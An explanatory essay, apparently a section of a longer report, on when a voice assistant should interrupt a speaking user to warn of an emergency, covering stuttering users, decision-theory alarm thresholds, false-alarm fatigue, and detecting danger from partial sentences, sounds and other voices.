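In the same team's survey of 61 people who stutter, 25 said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. Of the 59 who answered a question about what kept them from using assistants more, 36 named this problem. One participant wrote that it "creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse", so for that person each cut-off makes another more likely. Another already had to deal with people who tried to speak for them, and did not want a machine doing it as well. Being cut off in this way feels close to being overruled, even though the assistant has only misjudged a silence.

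Some phones let the user hold down a button while talking, so the phone doesn't have to detect when they have finished. All 27 participants who used a device with this function found it useful. But someone pouring descaler or steering a car may not have a free hand.

The problem persisted in 2026. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter, about 42% of whom used no voice-based AI. Those who used it complained that assistants stopped listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. Many found this so frustrating or worrying that they avoided such tools. The sample is small and came largely through speech therapists' networks, and some people may have avoided voice AI for other reasons. The survey can't show whether matters have improved since Apple's survey, because the two teams recruited differently and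 asked different questions.

Toyin and colleagues also found that most participants stuttered much more under pressure. A detector that works on someone's usual speech may therefore fail when they are frightened and trying to report a fire.

Full-duplex systems don't automatically avoid cutting users off. *DuplexSLA* (2026), a paper on a full-duplex speech model, tested whether systems stay quiet when a user pauses mid-turn. It describes the performance of open models without specific training for pauses as a collapse. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial and open set-ups on recordings of real people whose speech contained five kinds of disfluency. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime was the best at avoiding interruptions, with a figure of 13.5%, apparently the share of recordings in which it interrupted.

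The evidence for other groups is thinner. Plug and colleagues found that intrusive interruptions were more likely in consultations with older patients, but the patients made many of them. For people using a second language, interruptions fell by nearly 80% at the language-teaching company Speak, which suggests that turn-based systems had often cut learners off, though we can't tell from the figure how often. A silence timer will also cut off slow speakers whenever they pause for longer than its limit.

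The users who suffer most from accidental cut-offs also stand to gain slightly more time from a well-founded interruption, so an assistant should not rule out interrupting them. An assistant that allows for longer pauses takes longer to detect the end of a turn, which delays any warning held until then. At Apple's setting for severe stutter, detection comes 2.65 seconds later than at the general setting, and a deliberate interruption avoids that extra delay. People who speak slowly also take longer to finish speaking after a danger becomes clear.

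People who stutter may also receive more unfounded interruptions. Apple's speech recogniser made errors amounting to 49.2% of the intended words for speakers with a severe stutter, compared with 4.8% for those with a mild one. An assistant with the higher error rate would have difficulty judging whether the speaker is in danger. The recogniser dates from 2022, and its error rate on stuttered speech had fallen by about a third in five years, so the gap may be narrower now. Developers should still test for it before letting an assistant interrupt these users.

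### Why companies build assistants that wait

Designers have a commercial reason to avoid system interruptions, because customers dislike them. When the Chinese company Alibaba built a telephone system for customer service, its team asked customer-service professionals whether the machine should be allowed to interrupt callers (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Duplex Conversation*). Most human agents are not allowed to, and the team left the function out. When a caller hesitates, the system instead offers a backchannel such as "um-hum" to encourage them, and it waits for up to three seconds of silence before it treats the turn as over.

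This rule is sensible to copy for a call about a late parcel. It is a weaker guide for an assistant that people use while cooking or driving, because few customer-service callers are doing something dangerous. Other professions have different customs. An emergency call-handler, for instance, can hardly wait for a caller to finish a long account before asking for an address.

OpenAI advertised that the voice mode it launched in July 2026 would wait through pauses and would stay quiet and listen whenever the user asked, with no exception for danger.

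OpenAI also had people compare the new mode with the older Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the older mode in 75.7% of cases and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini in 69.2%. The margins are large, but we don't know how much of them waiting explains, because the new models also answer faster and more accurately. On a test of scientific reasoning, GPT-Live-1 at its highest setting scored 84.2%, against 45.3% for the older mode. Judges may have preferred the better answers and hardly noticed the pauses.

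The comparison also doesn't measure what people think of an assistant that interrupts them for a good reason. An unneeded interruption can spoil any short test conversation, but a real emergency will almost never occur in one. A company that tunes its product on such preferences will therefore often see the drawbacks of interrupting and hardly ever the benefits. This may partly explain a pattern that Ge and colleagues observed in 2025: commercial models could recognise an emergency in their answers but seemed to favour "polite listening over assertive interruption".

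A designer needs an experiment in which the same people receive justified and unjustified interruptions and then decide whether to keep using the assistant. The shorter turns in the experiment that Kennington and colleagues cite could mean that users had learned to be concise, or that they no longer felt welcome to talk. Plug and colleagues list two questions that remain open even for human doctors: how patients react to an interruption that comes with an excuse or explanation, and how interruptions affect patients' satisfaction, memory and feeling of control.

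### When help depends on the rest of the sentence

When a single, correct interruption prevents a serious injury, the user's irritation and lost train of thought are trivial by comparison. Someone who has just avoided inhaling chlorine won't complain about being cut off while talking about limescale.

Some of these losses also affect safety, because a person who has given up on voice assistants gets no warnings from one. If the people whom assistants cut off most are also the most likely to stop using them, they lose whatever protection an assistant could have offered, and no count of successful warnings will include them.

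An interruption can also hinder the rescue. Suppose a user says, "My dad's just collapsed, he's making a sort of gasping noise, we're not at home, we're at my aunt's, it's 40 Mill Lane." An assistant that interrupts at "collapsed" to say "Call an ambulance" tells the user something they probably know. It may also stop them from mentioning the gasping, which can be a sign of cardiac arrest, and the address, without which an ambulance may go to the wrong house.

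A rough calculation shows when this matters. Let *g* again be the seconds gained by interrupting, *p* the chance that the interruption loses a necessary detail, and *L* the time needed to get that detail back. On average, the interruption saves time only if

*g* > *p* × *L*

In the nine-second turn considered earlier, an interruption could save at most eight seconds. If it takes 30 seconds to get an address from a frightened person who has lost their train of thought, interrupting stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing the address exceeds about 27%. In the 49-second turn, where an interruption could save up to 48 seconds, it would save time even if it lost the address every time. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the worst case, in which the user never mentions the address again and nobody knows to ask for it.

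How likely this loss is depends on the technology. When Apple's older turn detector mistook a pause for the end of the user's turn, the system stopped listening and missed whatever the user said next. A full-duplex assistant listens while it speaks, so it can still catch "40 Mill Lane" if the user says it over a warning. The address is lost only if the user politely stops talking. The assistant can also ask for the lost words afterwards if it detects that they are missing.

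The case for interrupting is also stronger when the danger comes from what the user is doing, as with the descaler. The user can end that danger by stopping, and the rest of their sentence seldom matters to anyone's safety. When the user is reporting an emergency that someone else must deal with, the rest of the sentence may contain information the rescuers need, such as an address.

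## Weighing a missed emergency against a false alarm

When the user in the bathroom says "acid descaler", the assistant can't be certain that anyone is in danger. The user may be pouring it into a different bucket, or may be about to add that they rinsed the first one. Speaking up may interrupt the user needlessly, but if the assistant waits, the user may breathe in the gas before hearing a warning. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to compare these two mistakes.

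### A threshold for speaking

Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, given everything the assistant has heard so far. Let *B* be the net harm the assistant averts by speaking now instead of at the end of the turn, if the emergency is real. *B* is net because even a correct warning cuts into what the user is saying and may make them lose their train of thought. Let *C* be the harm from a false alarm, including irritation and lost trust.

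Speaking gains *B* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If *B* equals *C*, the assistant should interrupt only when an emergency is more likely than not. If *B* is 99 times *C*, the threshold falls to 1%. An assistant that interrupts at exactly that threshold is wrong 99 times out of 100, and the one correct warning just makes up for the 99 false alarms.

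The threshold also changes during the turn, because *B* counts only the harm that speaking now can avert. In the bathroom example, interrupting at 7.5 seconds brings the warning forward by 4.5 seconds, while interrupting at 11.1 seconds brings it forward by only 0.9 seconds. The assistant should therefore require more certainty at the later point, even though the chlorine is just as poisonous. Because the assistant doesn't know when the user will stop talking, it has to estimate *B* as well as *p*.

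Weather forecasters use almost the same rule. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose false alarms teach the villagers to ignore him. Running up the hill costs the village *C* whether or not there is a wolf, and staying at home when there is one costs it *L*. The boy should shout if the probability of a wolf, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*. Roulston and Smith put *C* at $60 (six villagers for an hour at $10) and *L* at $600 (three sheep at $200), so he should shout if the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Replacing *B* in the assistant's formula with *L* − *C*, the net benefit of a correct warning, gives their formula.

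### Horvitz's model

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research brought this reasoning to computer interfaces in 1999. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read the user's incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user had a certain goal, *G*, which was to schedule something. It then had to choose whether to take an action, *A*. Horvitz assigned a utility, meaning a number for how good the result is, to each of four outcomes:

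| | The user has the goal | The user does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The program acts | *u*(*A*, *G*) | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) |
| The program does nothing | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) |

The expected utility of acting is *p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, ¬*G*). The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form but uses the utilities in the lower row. The two are equal at a threshold that Horvitz calls *p*\*. For a voice assistant, *G* means "there is an emergency", *B* is the difference between the two entries in the left-hand column, and *C* is the difference between the two in the right-hand column. Solving for *p*\* gives *C*/(*C* + *B*).

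Horvitz also considered a third option, asking the user. Asking is less annoying than acting wrongly but less useful than acting correctly, so it is best at intermediate probabilities. LookOut therefore did nothing below a lower threshold, acted above an upper one and asked in between. Mutlu still taught this scheme in spring 2026, in a university course called Interaction Design Studio, under the labels "act", "ask" and "wait".

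The middle option, asking the user a question, is less useful to a voice assistant when its user is talking. LookOut's users were reading silently when its animated character spoke. If an assistant asks "Is that an acid you're pouring?" in the middle of somebody's sentence, it has already interrupted, and the question is nearly as disruptive to the user as a warning would be.

A companion paper from the same year deals with timing. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, wanted a computer to decide when to announce new email. The cost of an announcement depends on what the user is doing, which the computer can only guess from evidence such as the calendar, the keyboard and sounds in the room. Horvitz and colleagues therefore average the cost over the user's possible states of attention, *F*, given the evidence *E*:

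ECA = Σ *C*(*A*, *F*) × *p*(*F* | *E*)

ECA stands for the expected cost of alerting. On the other side of the balance is the value of the alert, EVTA. Each class of message, *H*, loses value at its own rate for every minute that it lies unread. If an alert makes the user read the message *g* minutes sooner, its value is

EVTA = *g* × Σ (rate of loss for *H*) × *p*(*H* | *E*)

The computer should announce the message if the net value, EVTA − ECA, is positive. In a voice assistant, *g* would be the seconds gained by interrupting, and the classes would be kinds of danger. The formula also accounts for the higher cost of alerting a user who is changing lanes.

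In one test of their email program, Priorities, one of the researchers rated the urgency of 200 messages by hand, and the program's estimates correlated with those ratings at 0.9. That is impressive for 1999, but the test covered only one person's inbox, and the researchers had trained the program on roughly equal numbers of urgent and ordinary messages. Emergencies make up a far smaller share of what people say to a voice assistant.

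### Why most alarms are false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one turn in 100,000 contains a time-critical emergency. A detector flags 90% of the turns that do and wrongly flags 0.1% of the turns that don't. In ten million turns, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No emergency | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

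The detector classifies 99.9% of harmless turns correctly, but it still produces about 111 false alarms for every correct one. When it flags a turn, the probability of an emergency is 90 in 10,090, or about 0.9%. This is just below the 1% threshold that applies when *B* is 99 times *C*, so in that case the assistant should stay silent.

Catching more emergencies would not change this, because even a detector that caught all 100 would raise *p* only to 0.99%. Reducing false flags from 0.1% of harmless turns to slightly less than 0.09% would raise *p* past the threshold. A developer in this position should therefore work on false flags first.

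By the same numbers, someone who speaks 50 turns a day to an assistant that interrupts at every flag would get a false alarm about every 20 days and a correct warning about once every six years.

Car makers face the same problem. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming, because collisions are so rare. For earthquake warnings, the review *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning* reproduces a formula from *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019), in which *r* expresses how well users tolerate false alerts. The system reduces total losses only if it issues fewer than *r* − 1 false alerts for each correct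 one. A *B* of 99 times *C* corresponds to an *r* of 100, which sets the limit at 99 false alarms for each correct one, and the detector in the example produces 111.

An alarm threshold can be set correctly and still produce many false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, engineers in almost all safety-related workplaces deliberately set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false. Under the formula, this is the right policy whenever *B* is very large compared with *C*.

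### Listening for another second

An assistant that has just flagged a turn can also keep listening for another second, in case the user adds something like "but then I read the label". Jones describes a similar trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the danger may pass or the sensor may be wrong.

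Suppose that one more second of listening removes nine out of ten false flags and none of the correct ones. Ten million turns then produce about 1,000 false flags and 90 correct ones. The probability that a flagged turn is an emergency rises from 0.9% to about 8%, well above the threshold.

Waiting the extra second prevents 9,000 false alarms but delays 90 correct warnings, so it is better than speaking at once if delaying one correct warning does less harm than 100 false alarms. The table gives the net benefit of each policy over ten million turns, with the harm from one false alarm as the unit.

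| Policy | *B* = 99*C* | *B* = 1,000*C* |
|---|---|---|
| Never interrupt | 0 | 0 |
| Interrupt at once when the detector flags a turn | −1,090 | 80,000 |
| Listen for one more second, which uses up 5% of *B* | 7,460 | 84,500 |
| Listen for one more second, which uses up 20% of *B* | 6,130 | 71,000 |

When *B* is 99 times *C*, interrupting at once does more harm than good. Waiting a second first makes interrupting worthwhile, unless the delay removes nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. When *B* is 1,000 times *C*, both policies are worthwhile, and the assistant should wait only if the delay removes less than a tenth of the benefit.

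The harm from waiting another second depends on how the loss grows over time. Horvitz and Seiver's 1997 paper, *Time-Critical Reasoning*, separates urgency, where the loss grows steadily with delay, from deadlines, where delay does almost no harm until a certain moment and then a great deal. Cardiac arrest is a case of urgency, while pouring descaler into bleach is a deadline, and an uncertain one, since the assistant doesn't know when the user will tip the bottle. If there is a 10% chance that the user tips it during the next second, waiting that second loses 10% of *B* on average. The assistant has less time to wait if the user says "I'm pouring" than if they say "I'm going to pour".

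A tenfold reduction in false flags is probably too optimistic. Chiang and colleagues' mathematics tutor made only about a quarter fewer wrong interruptions when it listened for an extra second per chunk. If a second of listening removed a quarter of the false flags in the example, waiting would be worthwhile only if the delay did less harm than about 28 false alarms. Listening longer also can't remove all uncertainty. Minson and colleagues found that even with an earthquake's exact size and location, a system often mispredicts how hard the ground will shake at a given place. An assistant that has heard every word may likewise be unable to determine whether a window is open.

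### When users stop responding

Everything so far assumes that the user acts on each warning, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding once about two-thirds of the alarms had been false. Roulston and Smith estimate that if the villagers had weighed costs rationally, they would have tolerated up to nine false alarms in ten.

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, studied this reaction in the laboratory and published the results in 1984 as *Cry Wolf*. He told people they were about to receive a painful electric shock, then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, each false alarm reduced people's trust in the warnings. Researchers now call this the cry-wolf effect.

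The same article describes a town where this seems to have happened. Carnation, in Washington State, lies below a large dam, and a siren is meant to sound if the dam fails, so that residents can flee. Between 2020 and 2024 it went off by mistake eight times. The first time, residents jammed the roads. After later alarms the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else had come. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real.

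Hospitals have the problem of false alarms on a larger scale. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of the alarms from patient monitors were false. Nurses in intensive care face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some nurses ignore them or switch them off. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse recalls a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because somebody had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but did not recover as well as the staff had hoped.

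In the example, 99% of the assistant's alarms would be false, the same proportion as for the worst of these monitors, but it would go off only once in 20 days. The hospital figures don't show whether the proportion of false alarms or their number matters more to users.

An experiment with drivers suggests that even a small proportion of false alarms can be too much. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short dashcam clips and asked them to report which side of the road a hazard appeared on. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and three quick beeps accompanied most of them. The 46 drivers responded about 0.4 seconds faster when the beeps came half a second before the hazard, and beeps that came a tenth of a second late still helped.

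In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, half the clips contained no hazard and some of the beeps were false. The beeps were 80% correct for one group and 50% correct for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster with beeps than without them. The beeps didn't help even the 80% group, whose drivers each heard 80 correct beeps and 20 false ones, a far better ratio than one correct warning for every 111 false alarms.

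This result may not apply directly to a talking assistant. The drivers were watching the screen for hazards and found most of them unaided, so a beep had little to add. Beeps also carry no information about what is wrong, whereas "that makes chlorine gas" gives users something they can check. Song and Wolfe suggest that they may have found no benefit because of the number of false alarms. Drivers in several earlier studies had heard eight or fewer in a session and still complied. Their result also differs from that of Wickens and Dixon (2007), who found that people performed better as alerts became more reliable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit displays from the same year, cites an older analysis by Sorkin and Woods, in which a person with an alarm did better than a person alone only if false alarms were fairly rare.

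Outside laboratories and hospitals, the evidence is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Yet a 2019 survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, described in Nautilus, found that residents of areas with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. People were also very bad at estimating how often the warnings were wrong. A 2015 review found little sign of a cry-wolf effect for hurricanes, tornadoes or floods. Other researchers, however, have linked high rates of false tornado alarms to more deaths and injuries.

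Part of the disagreement may come from whether people understand why a false alarm happened. Mackie (2023) reports in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for warning agencies, that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response to the next warning if they understand its cause, and that explanations can make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which the driver can't connect with anything on the road, from unnecessary alarms, where the driver can see the trigger but doesn't think it dangerous. Song and Wolfe list this simulator study among those in which imperfect warnings still made drivers brake sooner. A user who mentioned bleach and descaler can at least guess why an assistant wrongly warned them, but one interrupted during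 a story about a barbecue may not be able to.

### How lost trust changes the threshold

Let *q* be the share of warnings on which the user acts. A warning that the user ignores averts nothing but still interrupts them. The benefit of speaking therefore falls to roughly *qB*, while *C* stays the same, and the threshold becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *qB*)

If *B* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1% for a user who always complies, 2% for one who complies half the time, and about 9% for one who complies a tenth of the time.

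False alarms can therefore leave an assistant's threshold too low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each false alarm makes the user 1% less likely to act on the next warning. After 111 false alarms, *q* has fallen to 33% and the threshold should be 3%, although the dangers haven't changed. An assistant that had listened for the extra second would have given only about 11 false alarms over the same period. Its user would still act on 90% of warnings, and its threshold would be 1.1%, far below the 8% chance that one of its flags is a real emergency. A designer who thinks ahead will count the lost trust as part of *C* from the start, because each false alarm weakens every later warning.

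Roulston and Smith calculated how far forecasters should raise the probability threshold for issuing a warning when the public responds less to less reliable warnings. The adjustment helped most when acting cost 1% of the possible loss. In that case, raising the threshold from 1% to the best value, about 30%, more than halved the expected cost. In a simpler version of their model, the best threshold was 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather.

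However, the adjustment saved less than 5% when forecasters could rarely be confident and the public was very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rare under those conditions. A voice assistant listening for an emergency that occurs in one turn in 100,000 may well be in the same position, in which case raising its threshold would help little unless the detector also improved.

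Missed emergencies affect trust too. In an online experiment that Nautilus describes, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave people forecasts for ten seasons and let them pay for protection against extreme weather. People who often got false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not a warning came, because they had stopped believing the reassuring forecasts. But a user who has never known their assistant to miss a danger may take its silence to mean that the bucket is safe. The formula leaves this out because *B* measures only how much a warning helps the user who hears it.

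### Costs that fall on different people

The total benefits of a policy can exceed its costs even when some people only lose. Volcano warnings are an example. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, calculated what a forecasting program would have achieved at five volcanoes if people had acted on its alarms. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that the program would have reduced losses by about 90% but raised 40 false alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, tour operators and their customers would have borne most of the cost of false alarms, while missed eruptions killed and injured people on the island.

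With a voice assistant, 111 people lose their train of thought so that one can hear a warning. If everyone were equally likely to be that one person, each user might sensibly accept this in advance, as people buy insurance they will probably never claim on. But the chances aren't equal. People who stutter severely, for instance, may receive more false alarms without facing more danger. The user may also be interrupted for someone else's benefit, as when the assistant wrongly concludes that a relative has collapsed.

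Ardid and colleagues recommend breaking the total down into each group's losses and gains. For an assistant, that means measuring false alarms and missed emergencies for each group of speakers as well as on average. These measurements would show whether the assistant does more harm than good for any group, though they wouldn't settle what is fair.

### Lives and annoyance on one scale

Many people will object to equating any number of annoyed users with a death. A partial answer is that *B* measures a reduction in risk, and people accept small risks for convenience whenever they drive to a shop they could have walked to. Horvitz had already measured such risks in emergency medicine. In a 1991 paper with Rutledge, *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, he expressed the risk added by delaying treatment in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per second.

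Pricing a micromort gives awkward results. Ardid and colleagues cite official values of $2.7 million per life in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States, which make a micromort worth $2.70 or $12.50. If users would pay 50 cents to avoid a false alarm and *B* is 99 times that, *B* is worth $49.50, or about four micromorts at the American value and 18 at the New Zealand value.

Real emergencies involve far larger risks. In cardiac arrest, gaining eight seconds saves roughly one extra person in 430, or about 2,300 micromorts, which is worth $29,000 at the American value. The threshold for interrupting then falls to 0.0017%. In the invented example, 0.001% of turns contain an emergency, which is already close to that threshold, so the assistant should interrupt at almost any hint of one. Users would switch such an assistant off within a day, and then it would save nobody. For the most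 serious dangers, the limit on interrupting therefore depends mainly on how many false alarms users will tolerate, and hardly at all on the annoyance of a single one.

A designer can limit false alarms to, say, one per user per month and catch as many emergencies as that limit allows, without stating how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Ardid and colleagues point out that engineers do the reverse in earthquake warning, where they limit the chance of a missed earthquake and accept more false alerts. Setting a limit doesn't remove the trade-off, because, as Horvitz notes, anyone who sets a threshold directly is assuming some set of utilities without stating them. But people may be able to say how many interruptions they would tolerate in a month even if they can't say how many a life is worth.

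### Unknown probabilities and fixed rules

Nobody knows how often a turn contains an emergency, and the decision depends heavily on that rate. If ten turns in 100,000 do, a flag from the hypothetical detector means an 8% chance of an emergency, and the assistant should interrupt. If only one in a million does, the chance is 0.09%, and the assistant should stay silent. A language model's own estimate of *p* is no more reliable unless somebody has checked it against real cases, which are scarce because emergencies are rare.

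Ardid and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because they can find the best threshold for a volcano only in hindsight. They recommend starting with a threshold that does some good under a wide range of assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them, and adjusting it as records of alarms and eruptions accumulate. A company with millions of users would collect these records much faster than a volcano observatory, if it could find out which alarms had been real.

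Another reply is to stop estimating *p* during the conversation. Designers can instead write fixed rules for a short list of hazards, such as interrupting when a user says they are adding acid to bleach. They would still use the formula, but only once for each hazard, before release, when they have time to test the rule on recordings and debate how much harm a missed emergency or a false alarm would do.

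A short list also raises the base rate. Suppose that one in 50 turns that mention both bleach and an acid cleaner comes from somebody who is about to mix them. The harmless turns are hard to tell from the dangerous ones, so suppose that the detector wrongly flags a tenth of them, a hundred times the earlier rate. If it still catches 90% of the dangerous ones, a flagged turn has a 16% chance of being an emergency, compared with 0.9% when the assistant checked every turn for any emergency. These numbers are invented too, but a developer could measure the real ones by collecting a few thousand such turns, which is far easier than searching ten million for emergencies of every kind.

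Fixed rules also let a user learn what sets the assistant off, which according to Mackie's note should make a false alarm less damaging, and a hospital or car maker can adapt the list to its own setting. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses learned to manage alarms and set them for individual patients, which also reduced false alarms.

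The drawback is that the assistant stays silent about every danger that is not on the list. A designer could combine the two approaches by using fixed rules for the listed hazards and a much higher threshold, perhaps 50%, for everything else. The assistant would then still interrupt somebody who unmistakably describes an unlisted danger, but it would warn about most unlisted dangers only after the user had finished speaking.

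## Recognising an emergency before the speaker has finished

The formulas for deciding when to interrupt take *p*, the probability of an emergency, as given. In practice, the assistant must estimate *p* from sound within a second or two, often from only part of a sentence. An assistant that misses an emergency in a complete sentence is unlikely to catch it in half of one, so this section starts with complete sentences.

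### Emergencies stated in full

Early phone assistants often failed even when the user said plainly what was wrong and then waited for an answer. Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016), in *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence, and Physical Health*, tried nine statements on Apple's Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana. S Voice answered "My head hurts" with "It's on your shoulders". Only Siri responded to "I am having a heart attack" by referring the user to emergency services.

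Four years later, *Can Alexa, Cortana, Google Assistant and Siri save your life?* (Picard, Smith and colleagues, 2020) tested the four assistants with 123 questions about 39 first-aid topics. Google Assistant recognised the topic 98% of the time, but its advice matched first-aid guidelines only 56% of the time. For Amazon's Alexa, the figures were 92% and 19%. Siri's and Cortana's answers were too poor to analyse.

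Both studies predate assistants built on large language models. The emergency scores that Ge and colleagues collected in 2025 are a better guide to those assistants. On their scale from 0 to 5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live averaged 2.19, Freeze-Omni 1.84, VITA-1.5 1.72 and Moshi 0.81. Gemini and VITA-1.5 never started speaking before the user finished in these cases, so they heard everything the user said and still averaged less than half the maximum score. Gemini's average could mean that it partly recognised most emergencies, or that it handled some well and missed others entirely. Giving the same model the same sentences as text would show how much of the shortfall comes from mishearing and how much from poor judgement.

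### Half a sentence

When the sentence is incomplete, even a perfect listener can go wrong. In each of these invented examples, somebody who heard only the opening would have good reason to interrupt:

| What the assistant has heard | How the user goes on | What it really was |
|---|---|---|
| "She's drunk the poison and she can't breathe" | "and that's only chapter three" | The plot of a novel |
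| "My son stopped breathing" | "the night he was born, and now he's taller than me" | A past event |
| "The oven's on fire" | "is what I thought, but it isn't, it's just the light" | A negation |
| "Everybody out, there's a fire on the second floor" | "and then we time how long they take" | A drill |
| "I'm bleeding to death here" | "have you seen what they charge for printer ink?" | A joke |

More listening helps with some of these much sooner than with others. One or two more words are enough to show that an event is in the past. If the user speaks clearly, the assistant might not need even those, since a parent in the middle of an emergency would probably say "my son's stopped breathing" rather than "my son stopped breathing". But that "s" is easy to lose against the next word or in a noisy room. A user who is joking may never say so, and then the best clue is a laugh or a tone of voice.

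Someone describing a poisoning in a novel has probably already said that they are talking about a book, perhaps several minutes earlier. The assistant therefore has to remember the conversation as well as wait for the rest of the sentence. A detector that judged each few seconds of speech separately would raise a false alarm whenever the speaker described a murder in the plot.

The end of a sentence can also reveal an emergency that the beginning gave no sign of. "I've nearly finished the bathroom" sounds harmless until the user adds "but my eyes are streaming and I can't stop coughing".

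In terms of probability, the assistant has to average over all the ways in which the sentence might end. If *w* is what the user has said so far and *e* is a possible ending, then

*p* = Σ P(*e* | *w*) × P(emergency | *w*, *e*)

Suppose the user has said "There's smoke coming out of the". The next word might be "oven" (40% of the time, say), "chimney" (40%) or "barbecue" (20%). If smoke from an oven means an emergency half the time, from a chimney 1% of the time and from a barbecue 2%, the probability of an emergency, *p*, is about 21%. After the next word, *p* is either 50% or at most 2%. A single word can therefore settle whether the assistant should interrupt, so listening a little longer can be worth the delay.

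Language models ought to be good at recognising an emergency before the speaker has finished, because they learn by predicting which words come next, but this gives them no advantage with dangers the user never mentions.

### Sounds and other voices

The assistant may learn more from a smoke alarm, a gasp or a shout from the next room than from the user's words. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Interaction Model*, point out that full-duplex systems usually treat sounds other than speech as background. They built a model that processes sound in 0.4-second chunks and decides after each one whether to respond or stay silent. They also assembled a test of 644 sound events in categories such as traffic, equipment and human sounds. Some of the events are dangerous or otherwise worth a remark, and others are harmless.

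Xie and colleagues' own model made the right decision for 61.2% of single sounds and 62.8% of sounds in a series. Gemini 3 Flash scored 37.0% and 50.8%. One version of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 58.2% on single sounds to 32.1% on series, so a reasonable score on isolated clips is a poor guide to how a model will perform in a noisy kitchen. If the two kinds of sound were equally common, random guessing would be right about half the time, so even the best of these scores is unimpressive. Xie and colleagues' model also had an advantage, because they checked some of its training examples against the test's criteria.

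The model's accuracy was 58.9% on about two hours of natural recordings from homes, workplaces, stations and journeys, compared with 62.0% on matching synthetic sound. It did worst while people were travelling or commuting, where crowds and changing noise caused more false alarms. This weakness is a problem because a few seconds matter most in a moving vehicle.

Another person's voice is even harder to interpret, because the assistant has to work out who is speaking. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Still Between Us?* that current speech models often merge two speakers into one. In their example, a user asks "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion says "No, let's just get the usual". A model that misses the change of voice treats the reply as the user changing their mind.

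Mistaking two voices for one could be dangerous. Suppose the user says "I'm pouring in the descaler" and a partner at the door shouts "No, don't, there's bleach in there!" An assistant that hears only one voice could conclude that the user has noticed the problem and stopped, when the user may still be pouring. A transcript without speaker labels would not help, because the words are the same whether one person is speaking or two. Lee and colleagues trained their model on pairs of recordings with the same words, one with a single voice and the other with two, so that it had to learn the difference from the sound.

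Developers, however, mostly want assistants to ignore other people, and for good reasons, such as preventing responses to the television. When Lee and colleagues prepared their training data, they labelled a bystander's remark "actionable" if it helped with the user's task, for example by correcting a mistake in a request. They labelled everything else "ignorable", a choice they describe as practical and open to change. Read literally, their rule would make a shout of "There's smoke in the hall!" ignorable while the user is asking about train times, because the shout doesn't help with that request.

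Dong and colleagues give systems credit for staying silent while a bystander talks, and also require the next answer to leave out whatever the bystander said. This is right for chatter, but the assistant should keep analysing a voice even after it has decided not to answer it.

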